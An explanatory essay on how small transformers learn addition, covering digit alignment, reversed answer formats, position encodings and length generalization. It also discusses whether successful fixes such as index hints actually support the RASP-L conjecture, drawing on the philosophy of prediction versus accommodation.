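# Digit-position and number-tokenization changes as tests of how transformers do arithmetic

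## How does a transformer add numbers, and why does digit position matter?

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models. Researchers often train small transformers from scratch on addition problems alone. Addition has one right answer, endless examples and a procedure that schoolchildren master, so it is convenient for studying what a network has learned. A small transformer usually learns short sums quickly but fails on sums one digit longer than any in its training. One possible explanation is that the model cannot tell which digits belong in the same column. Researchers have tested this by changing how the model receives digit positions and how software splits numbers into pieces. Judging whether their results support the explanation requires some knowledge of how a transformer adds.

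### From text to the next digit

Take 653 + 49 = 702, the example that Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, work through. A transformer operates on tokens, the units into which software cuts text. In most addition experiments each digit and each sign is one token, so this sum has ten. (Some large models pack up to three digits into a token.)

The model predicts the next token by using the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could follow. In these experiments, the software appends the most probable token and runs the model again on the longer text. After "653 + 49 =", a correct model outputs 7, then 0, then 2. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the right next token becomes more probable.

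To produce that 7, the network must combine digits from different places in the sequence. Only the attention layers do this; the other main component, the feedforward block, processes each position separately (*Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, 2025). An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. To update the token at position m, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of each available token, turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and sums the values using those weights. The weight on position n is exp(q_m · k_n / √d) divided by the sum of the same expression over all available positions, where d is the number of entries in each vector. If nearly all the weight falls on the 3 and the 9, the layer's output gives the rest of the network the information it needs to compute the ones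 column.

The "available" tokens are the current token and those earlier in the sequence. A causal mask hides all later tokens, so each prediction depends only on the tokens before it. Transformers that apply this mask throughout, such as the GPT family, are called "decoder-only".

### Finding the digits and adding them

The school method works through columns from the right. In each column it adds the two digits and any carry from the column before, writes down the last digit of the total, and carries 1 if the total is 10 or more. For 653 + 49, the ones column gives 3 + 9 = 12, so it writes 2 and carries 1. The tens column gives 5 + 4 + 1 = 10, so it writes 0 and carries 1. The hundreds column gives 6 + 1 = 7, so the answer is 702.

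Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, split addition into two subtasks: identifying the right digits to add, and summing them with the preceding carry. They regard the second as easier because it has a finite set of inputs. There are 200 of them (ten digits, ten digits, carry or no carry). The first subtask is digit alignment, which means finding the digits with the same place value in both numbers and in the answer. A pupil using squared paper can see which digits match by looking down the columns, but a transformer receives the numbers as a row of tokens, without columns.

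A model also can't match digits by place value using a fixed distance between tokens. In 653 + 49, the two ones digits are three tokens apart. In 653 + 149, they are four apart, because the gap is always one more than the number of digits in the second number. Some experimenters pad the shorter number with zeros (653 + 049) so that both have the same length, but the gap still grows with that length.

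A trained model can fail at one of the two subtasks and still do the other correctly. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to write out its working for sums of up to three digits, then gave it 8465 + 3541. The network copied the numbers as 846 and 351, dropping a digit from each, and correctly added those to get 1197. This is only one example, but Lee and colleagues describe dropped digits as the model's characteristic error on four-digit numbers.

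### The order of writing

People write numbers with the largest place first, which is an awkward order for a model that outputs one token at a time. For example, 653 + 46 = 699, but 653 + 47 = 700. Raising the ones digit by one changes the hundreds digit, because the tens column sums to 9 and so passes on any carry it receives. More generally, Lee and colleagues state as a lemma that an algorithm that outputs the most significant digit first must have access to every digit of both numbers from the start. A transformer has that access because the whole question precedes the equals sign, but it has to work out all the carries at once, before its first output token, which is a complicated function to learn.

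The reversed format writes the answer with the ones digit first, so 653 + 49 = 702 becomes 653 + 49 = 207. A second lemma shows that an algorithm for this format needs, at each step, only the two digits in the current column and the carry from the previous one. The answer so far does not contain that carry, but the model can recover it from the previous column. In this example, the tens column has 5 and 4 and its answer digit is 0, so a carry must have come in from the ones column and another must go out to the hundreds column.

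Some researchers also reverse the two input numbers, which helps with alignment. When only the answer is reversed, each new output digit is one place further right while the matching input digits are one place further left, so the distance between them grows by two with every column. When all three numbers are reversed and padded to the same length, that distance stays constant within a sum.

Later papers credit Lee and colleagues with finding that reversal helps. Their main test used three-digit addition and a model of about 10.6 million parameters. In the ordinary format, accuracy levelled off slightly above 85%, even with 10,000 training examples. In the reversed format, the model went from failure to perfect addition between 1,000 and 4,000 examples. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) reports the same advantage in a separate test of three-digit addition.

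The lemmas describe what an algorithm needs but leave open what training finds. Lee and colleagues examined this more directly in a further experiment. They replaced the first two digits of the answer with random wrong ones and recorded the third digit the model produced. The reversed-format model was never off by more than 1 and was exactly right 81% of the time, as one would expect if it summed the column correctly but used an unreliable carry. The ordinary-format model was exactly right only 50% of the time, even though its third digit is the ones digit, which depends on no carry and no other part of the answer. The model had evidently learned to rely on digits that are irrelevant to the task.

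Reversing the answer digits does not always help. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the largest of three GPT-3 models on 1,000 examples, the reversed format raised addition accuracy from 34% to 80.9% but lowered subtraction accuracy from 84.8% to 66.0%. They suspect that the model had to unlearn the ordinary format. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) also reports that, on sums of four numbers, transformers learn the answer digits in a different order from humans, whether the answer is written forward or reversed. So the reversed format allows a simple column rule but does not ensure that training proceeds column by column.

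### Marking where a token stands

Attention by itself does not account for the order of tokens, so without a mask or position information, 653 and 356 would be the same collection of digits. A position encoding is any method of supplying position information, and the choice of method matters a good deal for longer inputs.

The oldest approach is the absolute position embedding (APE), which has a separate vector for each position. The model adds this vector to the token's vector before the first layer. In the version most relevant here, the model learns the position vectors during training, along with its other parameters. Another version computes them from sine and cosine waves, which gives a vector for any position. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, found that the sine and cosine version also did poorly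 on inputs longer than those in training.

Relative encodings use the distance between two tokens instead of their position numbers. The language model T5, for instance, adds a learned number to each attention score according to the distance, and uses the same number for all distances beyond a threshold.

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) also encodes the distance between tokens, but does so by rotating pairs of coordinates in each query and key through an angle proportional to the token's position. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) explains that the rotation preserves the length of the vectors, and that the dot product of a query at m with a key at n then depends on position only through the difference m − n. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes RoPE as a core component of modern transformers. However,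 Kazemnejad and colleagues found that on longer inputs it behaved more like APE than like the other relative schemes.

Decoder-only models can also work without position encoding (NoPE), because the causal mask reveals position. The token at position t can attend to exactly t tokens, so a layer that spreads its attention evenly gives each a weight of 1/t, from which later computation can recover t. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that a NoPE model can represent both absolute positions and relative distances. Across their ten tasks, it matched or beat the best explicit scheme on longer inputs. But *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) notes that the APE models in those tests had never trained on the later positions, and that APE is stronger than NoPE when training covers all positions.

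*Functional Interpolation for Relative Positions Improves Long Context Transformers* (Li, You and colleagues, 2023) introduces FIRE, a relative encoding designed for longer inputs. For a current token at position i and an earlier one at j, FIRE feeds the ratio (i − j)/i to a small learned function and adds the result to the attention score. A token 5 places back from position 20 gives 0.25, and so does a token 10 places back from position 40. The ratio stays between 0 and 1 at any length, so a longer sequence never produces a value outside the trained range. The full version also takes logarithms, which sharpens differences between nearby tokens, and uses a learned minimum length as the divisor in short sequences. Zhou and colleagues found that FIRE did clearly better than NoPE on addition, contrary to the earlier ranking. However, they also used the reversed format and index hints (marker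 tokens placed before the digits), so the two studies did not test the schemes under the same conditions.

### Why longer sums are the test

Length generalization means solving problems correctly when they are longer than any in training. The usual score is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if every digit is correct. Even a low error rate per digit therefore greatly reduces the score on long numbers. A model that got each digit right 99% of the time, independently, would score about 37% on 100-digit answers. Zhou and colleagues found that, excluding two runs with almost no correct answers, over 90% of the errors in wrong 100-digit answers were single-digit errors.

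Large commercial models have this problem too. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, tested several on basic number tasks, including arithmetic. GPT-5.4's exact-match accuracy fell from 76.6% on ordinary lengths to 40.2% on longer ones, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 82.2% to 50.0%. With extended reasoning, Gemini 3's accuracy fell only from 86.4% to 85.0%, but the model used about 21 times as many tokens per request as with minimal reasoning.

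Unseen sums of familiar length can rule out simple memorization but not other shortcuts, so a model should also be tested on longer problems. Lee and colleagues withheld half of all numbers below 1,000 from training, and their reversed-format model still added the withheld numbers perfectly, so it had not simply memorized its examples. Yet when they removed the digit 5 from the ones place in training, accuracy on sums with a 5 there dropped to 66%, whereas the school method treats a 5 the same in every column. That method also repeats the same step for every column, so a model that has learned it should still work with an extra digit, while a model with a shortcut tied to familiar lengths should not. A model they trained on up to seven digits failed at eight. They concluded that their models had learned a "mapping function constrained to trained digit lengths" rather than a flexible algorithm.

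Position embeddings could also cause such failures. Suppose a model with learned APE trains on adding numbers of up to five digits. The longest example takes 18 tokens: ten digits in the question, two signs and six digits in the answer. Adding six-digit numbers can take 21. The last three answer digits are then at positions 19, 20 and 21, for which the model has either no vector or an untrained one. In the second case, the model adds an arbitrary vector to the digit at position 19 when it reads that digit to predict the next one, and this distorts every query and key computed from the result. The model could therefore fail on six-digit numbers even if it had learned a correct rule for adding columns.

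Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) addressed this fault in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*. Their method draws position numbers at random from a range much wider than any test will need, then sorts them, so a five-token input might receive positions 12, 90, 401, 733 and 1,650. This preserves the tokens' order and, over many examples, trains the model on the whole range. With training lengths up to 40, test lengths up to 500 and a range of 2,048, accuracy rose by an average of 12 percentage points across 15 tasks. The method requires choosing a maximum length in advance. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) removed that requirement in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* by drawing fractional positions from a fixed interval. Performance still declines as inputs grow, and the gains they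 single out are in copying, reversing and sorting.

Even with randomized positions, accuracy on addition stayed low. On binary numbers, the best randomized scheme of Ruoss and colleagues reached 64.5%, compared with 54.3% for the best ordinary scheme and 50% for guessing. So unfamiliar position numbers cannot be the whole problem. Lee and colleagues found further evidence of this when they trained a reversed-format model on only one-digit and three-digit numbers, and it failed on two-digit sums. Two-digit sums are shorter than the three-digit sums in training, so the model had seen every position before. But the digits were at different positions. Position 3 can hold the ones digit of the first number in a three-digit sum, but it holds the plus sign in a two-digit sum.

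## When does a successful fix support an explanation?

Suppose a team suspects that its model fails on long sums because it cannot tell which digits share a column. The team labels every digit with its column, trains a new model and finds that it is far more accurate on long sums. The labels plainly help, but whether the result also supports the team's explanation depends partly on what the team had committed to predicting before it saw the result.

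### Three grades of evidence

In the invented examples that follow, each team trains on sums of up to 10 digits and tests on sums of 20.

An **advance prediction** is a result that an explanation implies and that someone states before running the experiment. For example, a team predicts that if misalignment causes the errors, column labels will raise accuracy above 80%, while the same labels attached to the wrong columns will leave it below 10%. It then trains both models and gets 90% and 4%. If either prediction had failed, that would have counted against the explanation.

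A **design rationale** is a reason for making a change. It implies that the change should help, but not how much or in which cases. Suppose a team adds labels to help a model find matching digits, and accuracy rises from 5% to 60%. The team had its reason before it saw the result, but a rise to 20% or 95% would have fitted that reason equally well. If the labels had failed, the team would probably have tried different ones before giving up the explanation.

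An **after-the-fact explanation** is an account someone fits to a known result. For example, a team tries several kinds of label, finds that letters work and numerals don't, and suggests that the model confuses numeral labels with the digits of the sum. That may well be right, but if numerals had worked instead, the team could have explained that result too, by pointing out that the model gets more practice with numerals, which also appear in the sums.

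A design rationale is less like a prediction than it may seem, because researchers are poor at forecasting which ideas will work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists which research idea in each of 45 pairs had done better on benchmarks. Five specialists judged each pair, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. The pairs were difficult, and choosing between two ideas is harder than saying whether one of them beats doing nothing, but the losing ideas presumably had plausible rationales too.

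Language models can learn to make better forecasts. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small model that picked the winner in 77.1% of a different set of pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Wen and colleagues reached a similar 77.0% by training GPT-4.1 on outcomes alone, but only 48.0% when they also trained it on its own written reasoning. So a good forecast need not come from a good explanation, and a correct guess counts as an advance prediction here only if the explanation implied it.

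### Does it matter which came first?

Philosophers have argued since at least the 1840s about whether a theory gains more support from predicting a result than from accommodating it. A theory accommodates a result if it was built to fit that result, and predicts the result if it fits without having been built to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell, who held that a theory could not predict a surprising result correctly by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the "ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes later made a more useful objection. People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some earlier grounds for it, and Keynes thought that those grounds make the hypothesis stronger, so a guess made without them gains no support from preceding the data.

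Patrick Maher's thought experiment supports Whewell's side. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results beforehand, ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person far more about the last toss, although both have endorsed the same sequence. Maher's explanation is that 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method, since the probability of getting them by luck is (1/2)^99. Marc Lange then changed the example so that the tosses alternate between tails and heads. The two people then seem about equally credible, because anyone can see the pattern. This suggests that the timing of a prediction matters as a clue to something else, such as whether a real regularity connects the results.

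That is roughly the position called weak predictivism: successful prediction is a sign that a theory has some other virtue. Strong predictivism is the view that prediction is better than accommodation in itself. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) describes the weak version as widely accepted and the strong version as widely criticized. Hardly anyone now defends the extreme view that accommodated results count for nothing. Deborah Mayo's counterexample is a teacher who averages a class's test scores and concludes that the class average is that number. The teacher built the conclusion to fit the data, but the conclusion could hardly fit the data if it were false.

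Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that successful prediction can be evidence that a theory is not overfitted. A curve with enough adjustable terms can pass through every point on a graph, but it then follows the random measurement errors as well as the real pattern and does badly on new points. In their example, Penny proposes a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data and fits a theory to them. If we know nothing else about the two theories, Penny's success gives us a reason to think that she did not overfit, which Annie's good fit does not.

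Their argument also limits the value of prediction. If we can inspect both theories, we can check for overfitting directly, for instance with a score devised by Hirotugu Akaike:

log Pr(data | L(M)) − k

Here M is a family of curves, L(M) is the curve in that family that best fits the data, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. A better fit raises the score, and each extra parameter lowers it. Hitchcock and Sober argue that once we have the scores, it no longer matters who predicted the data and who accommodated it. It also doesn't matter who did which when Penny and Annie propose the same theory.

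However, nobody can compute such a score for the claim that a transformer misaligns digits. *State of the field* (Douglas and Magnus, 2013) makes this point about explanatory theories generally. Such theories can also be overfitted, but they have no agreed list of parameters to count, and scientists seldom see all of a theory's features clearly while they are still working on it, so a successful prediction remains a useful check.

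An example from John Worrall shows what overfitting an explanation might look like. The wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of sodium light, so physicists calculate it from the bright and dark fringes it produces. The fringes are good evidence for that wavelength if light is a wave, but they do little to show that light is a wave. The alignment explanation similarly does not specify what the labels should look like, where they should go or how many the model needs. If a team chooses these details by trying versions until one scores well on long sums, the score is good evidence for that version but much weaker evidence for the explanation behind it.

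Dellsén adds, in favor of accommodation, that scientists who have publicly made a prediction have a motive to distort the data to fit it, whereas those who fit a theory to the data afterwards can change the theory instead. The argument is compatible with weak predictivism, and such bias is probably less of a worry for addition experiments, which outsiders can easily repeat, than for clinical trials.

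A predicted result also does not have to be new. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity, but many philosophers count it as a prediction because Einstein apparently did not use it to construct the theory. Similarly, an alignment explanation would gain support if it accounted for an old, puzzling failure that researchers had not used to develop it.

### What a repaired model leaves open

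A successful fix gives only limited support to an explanation, even if the explanation clearly predicted it in advance. If a pupil who gets long sums wrong on plain paper gets them right on squared paper, we have some reason to think that the pupil was misplacing digits. The usual transformer experiment is more like teaching a second pupil on squared paper from the start, because it trains a new network with digit-position labels. The labels change what the network learns, so it may use a different method from the old network rather than the same method with a fault corrected.

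Small design changes might have such an effect. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add numbers modulo 59, so that totals wrap around like hours on a clock face. The networks represented the numbers as points on a circle. A network with ordinary attention added the two angles, while one with constant attention weights averaged the two points and found which slice of the circle the average lay in. The evidence for averaging was that the second network's confidence in the right answer depended on the difference between the two numbers. Averaging implies this dependence because points on opposite sides of a circle average to its center, where all the slices meet.

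Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that conclusion. They analyzed whole groups of neurons across hundreds of trained circuits and concluded that both designs implement the same algorithm. High accuracy could not show who is right.

A fix can also work for a reason other than the one its designers had in mind. Batch normalization, a standard technique for training image networks, rescales the values inside a network so that each has a fixed mean and variance over a batch of examples. *Batch Normalization* (2015) justified this as a way to reduce "internal covariate shift", the change in later layers' inputs as earlier layers learn, which should slow training. The method matched the best ImageNet classifier's performance with 7% of the training steps.

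Three years later, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the rationale in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* by putting the instability back. They added random noise after the normalization step, with a mean and variance that changed at every training step. This made the inputs to later layers less stable than in a network without normalization, yet the noisy network trained much better than that network and almost as well as the normalized one without noise. They attribute the benefit of normalization to a smoother training objective, on which larger steps are safe. The original explanation was probably wrong, even though the success of the fix had appeared to support it for three years.

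A single fix often changes several things, which makes its success harder to interpret. Column labels written as extra tokens show which digits match, but they also lengthen the sequence and give the network additional computation before each digit. They may also help it track how much of the answer it has written. Researchers also combine fixes, as Zhou and colleagues did when they used FIRE with the reversed format and index hints. A high score for the combination does not show what each part contributed.

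### Making the inference stronger

In Mayo's sense, a test is severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. Predicting that accuracy will rise is not a severe test of the alignment explanation, because extra computation or lucky tuning could raise accuracy too. Predicting where the fix will not help is a better test. Column labels show which digits to add but not what to carry. If the labels work only by aligning digits, a model that also handles carries badly should still fail on sums such as 999,999 + 1. General theories of length generalization should likewise identify tasks on which a given position scheme fails.

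Controls can show which part of a fix caused the gain. A team could shuffle the labels differently in each example, which keeps the sequence length and tokens the same but means the labels no longer match. If most of the gain remains, alignment was not its main cause. Another control, used in work on position coupling, starts ordinary position embeddings at a random number. This trains the later positions without showing which digits belong together.

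It also helps to look inside the trained model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a mechanistic explanation as one that describes internal variables and causal pathways, predicts behavior on new examples and allows tests by intervention. For addition, a researcher could swap the column labels on the 4 and the 9 in 653 + 49. A model that aligns digits by their labels should then answer 747, which is 653 + 94, while one that relies on digit order should still answer 702. The researcher could then try to produce the same change by overwriting whichever internal vector seems to encode the column.

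An attention heatmap that highlights the right digits would be weaker evidence. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reports the criticism that such heatmaps often describe a model without testing any claim about it. It calls for a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervention and clear criteria for failure. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) describes an interpretability project that fixed numerical pass marks before the analysis. These prevented failed claims from being softened, which led to three of the project's most useful results, including a negative answer to one of its own conjectures.

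All these tests concern the repaired model. To explain the original failure, researchers also need evidence from the model that failed. Misalignment should produce particular wrong answers. For example, a model that shifts 49 one column to the left should answer 653 + 49 with 1143, which is 653 + 490. Lee and colleagues found a little of this direct evidence in a network that dropped a digit from each number and then added the rest correctly.

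### Why papers seldom show the order of events

A research paper normally presents the idea before the results, even if the results came first. Mule and colleagues remark that the reasoning behind a result often consists of insights gained only after seeing it. Presenting such an insight as a prior hypothesis is called HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) describes it as a recurrent trend in the field. According to *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021), researchers can do this by trying many ideas on a benchmark and publishing only the most promising.

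Readers would have trouble detecting a hypothesis that was changed to fit the results. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) imagines a researcher, Ann, who expects one training technique to win, finds that another does, and writes that she had expected the winner all along. Her data are sound and her finding is useful. One of the two debaters defends her by comparing her with a colleague who has the same hunch and searches for datasets until he finds some on which his favorite wins. But a reader of Ann's paper could not tell that her original hypothesis had failed.

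Preregistration addresses the problem by having researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before the study begins. Readers can then compare the plan with the published account, though *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) points out that the plan must be detailed enough. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) objects that readers can recognize poor theorizing without a registered plan, and that researchers can openly say when a hypothesis came after the results. Both points are fair, but the second depends on researchers volunteering that information.

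Without a registered plan, publication dates can sometimes show that an explanation came before its test. If one group publishes an explanation and another later tests something it implies, nobody can have fitted the explanation to that test. But the second group may still have tried several tests and reported only the one that worked.

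## Did the RASP-L conjecture predict that index hints would help?

Index hints are column labels in the form of extra tokens. A marker such as "a" or "b" stands before each digit, and digits with the same place value have the same marker. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, found that small transformers with these hints could add longer numbers than any they had trained on. They present the hints as an application of a general conjecture about which tasks transformers can extend to longer inputs, so this is a good case for asking whether anyone predicted the gain. (The first author here is Hattie Zhou. Yongchao Zhou, whose 2024 study came up earlier, later tested index hints with other position encodings.)

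### A programming language for transformers

The conjecture relies on RASP-L, a restricted version of the programming language RASP, which other researchers introduced in 2021 to describe what a transformer can compute. Each line of a RASP-L program corresponds to at most one transformer layer. A program takes a sequence of tokens and returns a sequence of the same length, whose last entry is the predicted next token.

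Some operations change the value at each position separately, as a feedforward block does. Others imitate attention. At each position, the program checks that position and every earlier one against a yes-or-no condition, such as whether it holds the same token. It then takes the average, maximum or minimum of the values at the positions that pass. The program has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Steps repeat only when the whole program runs again for each new output token.

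A one-line program can sort a list by repeatedly outputting the smallest token that is larger than the current one. If the list is 4, 12, 3, 7 and the program has just output 4, the next token is 7. The program works for lists of any length, and a transformer that had learned it would too.

RASP-L leaves out some operations that a transformer could perform in principle but would probably not learn. Values must be small whole numbers, and operations on positions are restricted further. A program may compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it may not halve a position or add two positions. Hattie Zhou and colleagues reason that a transformer gets its positions from vectors it learned in training, and vectors that allow halving on sequences of 20 tokens may not allow it on sequences of 50.

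### The conjecture

The conjecture concerns decoder-only transformers that have trained until they perform almost perfectly on their training distribution. Such a model is likely to generalize to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

- Realizability: a single transformer with fixed weights can compute the right next token at every input length.
- Simplicity: a RASP-L program can express that computation.
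- Diversity: the training data are varied enough to rule out shortcuts. More exactly, no shorter RASP-L program gets the training distribution right but goes wrong outside it.

The conjecture rests on the idea that a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data. An experiment on counting from one number to another illustrates the diversity condition. Models trained on sequences of every length up to 60 counted almost perfectly in sequences of up to 150. Models trained on sequences of a single length did not generalize at all, presumably because a shortcut such as stopping after a fixed number of tokens fit their training data.

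The test of the conjecture compared "easy" tasks, which had a known simple RASP-L program, with "hard" tasks, which had no known one. The easy tasks were counting, sorting, finding the most frequent token and copying a sequence of distinct tokens. The hard tasks were addition, parity (whether a string contains an odd number of 1s) and copying a sequence with repeated tokens. Models generalized well on the easy tasks and poorly or not at all on the hard ones.

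The two copying tasks give the clearest comparison. When all the tokens are distinct, a model can find its last written token in the original sequence and copy the one after it. Models trained on sequences of up to 40 tokens copied sequences of 50 perfectly. When there are only two possible tokens, the last one written occurs many times in the original, so the model has to track its place by position. Models failed at this task on sequences longer than those they trained on.

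### How index hints replace position arithmetic

Addition has a similar difficulty. Matching digits are 3 places apart in 54 + 37 = 91, but that distance grows with the length of the numbers. A RASP-L program can move a fixed number of places, but it can't calculate the distance and move by that amount, because that would be arithmetic on positions.

Hattie Zhou and colleagues give an ordinary Python program for addition and mark the steps that RASP-L forbids. The program halves the length of the input to find where the second number starts, works from right to left, runs a loop over the columns and reads the input at positions it has calculated. They consider the operations on positions the biggest obstacle.

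With index hints and a reversed answer, the same sum becomes a5b4 + a3b7 = b1a9. Here "a" marks the tens and "b" marks the ones. The authors' RASP-L program for this format first pairs up the digits in the question. At the 3, it takes the marker just before it, which is a, finds the first a in the sequence and reads the digit after it, which is 5. It stores the total, 8. At the 7, the same steps give 4 + 7 = 11. The program then writes the answer one token at a time:

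| Answer so far | What the program does | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Copies the last marker before the equals sign | b |
| b | Finds the stored total for b, which is 11, and keeps the last digit | 1 |
| b1 | Moves from b to the marker for the next column | a |
| b1a | Finds the stored total for a, which is 8, and adds 1 because the previous total was over 9 | 9 |

If the previous total was exactly 9, the program infers the carry from whether it wrote a 0 there.

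The program looks up each digit or total by finding an earlier copy of a token and reading what follows it. Even simple transformers reliably learn attention heads that do this, called induction heads. Because the program matches markers instead of calculating positions, it never has to work out how long the numbers are.

Longer sums need more markers, though, and a marker absent from training would be no better than an untrained position vector. The 2024 conference version of *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* addresses this by giving each example a random run of markers from a longer ordered list, so one two-digit sum might use a and b while another used q and r. Over many examples, the model could learn all the markers and their order. Ruoss and colleagues similarly randomized position numbers, but those did not show which digits belonged together.

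Index hints also allow a RASP-L program for the ordinary order, a5b4 + a3b7 = a9b1, but it is longer because it must work out the carries in advance. In effect, it skips any columns to the right that total exactly 9 and checks whether the next one totals more than 9. In the published code, working out the carry takes ten lines in this order and three in the reversed order.

### Results on 50-digit sums

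The models in these experiments had six layers and learned absolute position embeddings. Each training sequence contained several sums, shifted by random amounts so that every position vector received training. Even so, models without index hints scored about 0% on sums five or more digits longer than those in training. This held in all 20 runs at every training length up to 45 digits. Untrained position vectors therefore can't explain the failure.

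The authors then trained models with hints on sums of up to 30, 35, 40 or 45 digits and tested them on 50 digits, again with 20 runs for each training length. "Easy carry" test sums had random digits. "Hard carry" test sums had the longest possible chain of carries, as in 381 + 619 = 1000, where a carry from the ones column passes through every other column.

Random sums almost never contain long carry chains. Two random digits total 9 one time in ten, so the chance that the next k columns all total 9 and pass a carry along is 1 in 10^k. A model can therefore do well on random sums by looking only a few columns to the right.

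With index hints, models generalized on easy carries in both ordinary and reversed digit order. On hard carries, most reversed-order models added 50-digit numbers perfectly once their training length exceeded 40 digits, while ordinary-order models did not generalize at all.

If hints align digits but do nothing for carries, we would expect them to fail in the ordinary order, as they did. If they had worked mainly by giving the model extra computation, we might have expected some improvement on long carries too.

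The authors next replaced the random-digit training sums with sums generated by carry-chain length. They first chose the length, with every value from zero to the full number equally likely, and then generated a sum with that chain. After this "balanced carry" training, models using the ordinary digit order also generalized to hard carries at 50 digits. So these models could handle long carries, and the earlier ones had probably learned a shortcut that the random training sums did not rule out.

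The successful models generalized only 5 to 10 digits beyond their training length, whereas the RASP-L program works at any length its supply of markers allows. The researchers did not expect perfect generalization, because training is noisy and numerical precision is limited. Generalization was also worse across their tasks when they replaced the learned position embeddings with rotary ones. The conjecture doesn't explain that difference, because changing the embeddings left each task and its shortest program the same.

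The experiments also lack a control with mismatched markers, so the markers might have helped partly by getting the model to stop in the right place. After examining its counting models, the paper concluded that they probably failed on longer sequences because they stopped too early.

### What did the authors predict?

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* says its conjecture can "go beyond post-hoc explanations" because it was used to design changes with predictable effects. The workshop version predicts that transformers are likely to generalize on a task with a short RASP-L program and unlikely to do so otherwise, and it describes the improvements on addition and parity as expected. But every version presents the conjecture together with the results, so there is no dated record of what the authors expected before they ran the experiments. We can only ask what the conjecture implied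 and how much of that people already knew.

The researchers who proposed the conjecture already knew that plain addition fails on longer numbers. The conjecture attributes this failure to the ban on position arithmetic, but they appear to have chosen that rule partly to fit such failures. The conference version of the paper reports that models often fail to learn position arithmetic in a way that generalizes, and explains that RASP-L restricts operations on positions for this reason. The failure of plain addition is therefore weak evidence for the conjecture.

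The benefit of hints was not entirely new either. The RASP-L paper cites two earlier papers, from 2021 and 2023, which found that position tokens in the prompt can help with longer inputs, but it says they offered no framework for understanding why. Its own account goes further, because anyone can check before training a model that the program with hints works at every length. However, the paper acknowledges that it can't predict how far a model will generalize. A gain of two digits or of 200 would have fitted the conjecture about as well as the gain it reports, so the account is mostly a rationale for the design, though an unusually detailed one.

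The contrast between forward and reversed addition comes closer to an advance prediction. Lee and colleagues had already shown that reversing the answer helps, and the RASP-L paper credits them for it. The conjecture adds a reason to expect the greatest advantage on long carry chains, because the two programs differ in how they handle the carry. Someone who believed only that reversed addition is "simpler" would have had no reason to look at carry chains in particular.

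Even this prediction is loose, because the simplicity condition requires only that a RASP-L program exists, and the authors wrote one for the ordinary order. By that standard, ordinary-order addition with hints should generalize if the training data are diverse enough. It failed on hard carries, which insufficient diversity could explain, but the authors concede that they can't determine in advance what kind of diversity a task needs. If the ordinary order had succeeded, they could have concluded that random sums were diverse enough. Only the opposite result, in which the ordinary order generalized and the reversed order failed, would have been hard to explain.

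Balanced carry sampling was a useful further test because it acted on the supposed cause of the failure. The authors reasoned that ordinary-order addition should be learnable with more careful training data, and it was. If the model had still failed, it would have failed to generalize despite a known program and plenty of long carries. The authors could still have replied that the program was too long, since the conjecture sets no limit on what counts as short.

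The classification of tasks has a related weakness. The authors counted a task as hard when they could not write a simple program for it, but someone else might find one. They acknowledge that finding the shortest program for a task is probably intractable. This matters more for claims that a model will fail at a task, including addition without hints, than for claims about the easy tasks, where the authors could show the program.

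Some of the better evidence that the conjecture can predict results comes from a task other than addition, finding the most frequent token in a list. Writing out each token's count before answering makes the RASP-L program more complex, because the program must turn an internal count into a written number. The conjecture therefore implies that this step should hurt generalization, although it seems helpful. Models that wrote out the counts did generalize much worse, even when only the final answer was scored.

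In another test, a model had to decide whether 20 bits were all 1s, but the last five bits were always 1 during training. A rival theory holds that transformers learn the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the data, which implies that the model should ignore those five bits. The shortest RASP-L program instead searches the whole input for a 0, so the RASP-L account implies that the model should check them. The trained transformer scored 100% when the 0s appeared only in the last five places.

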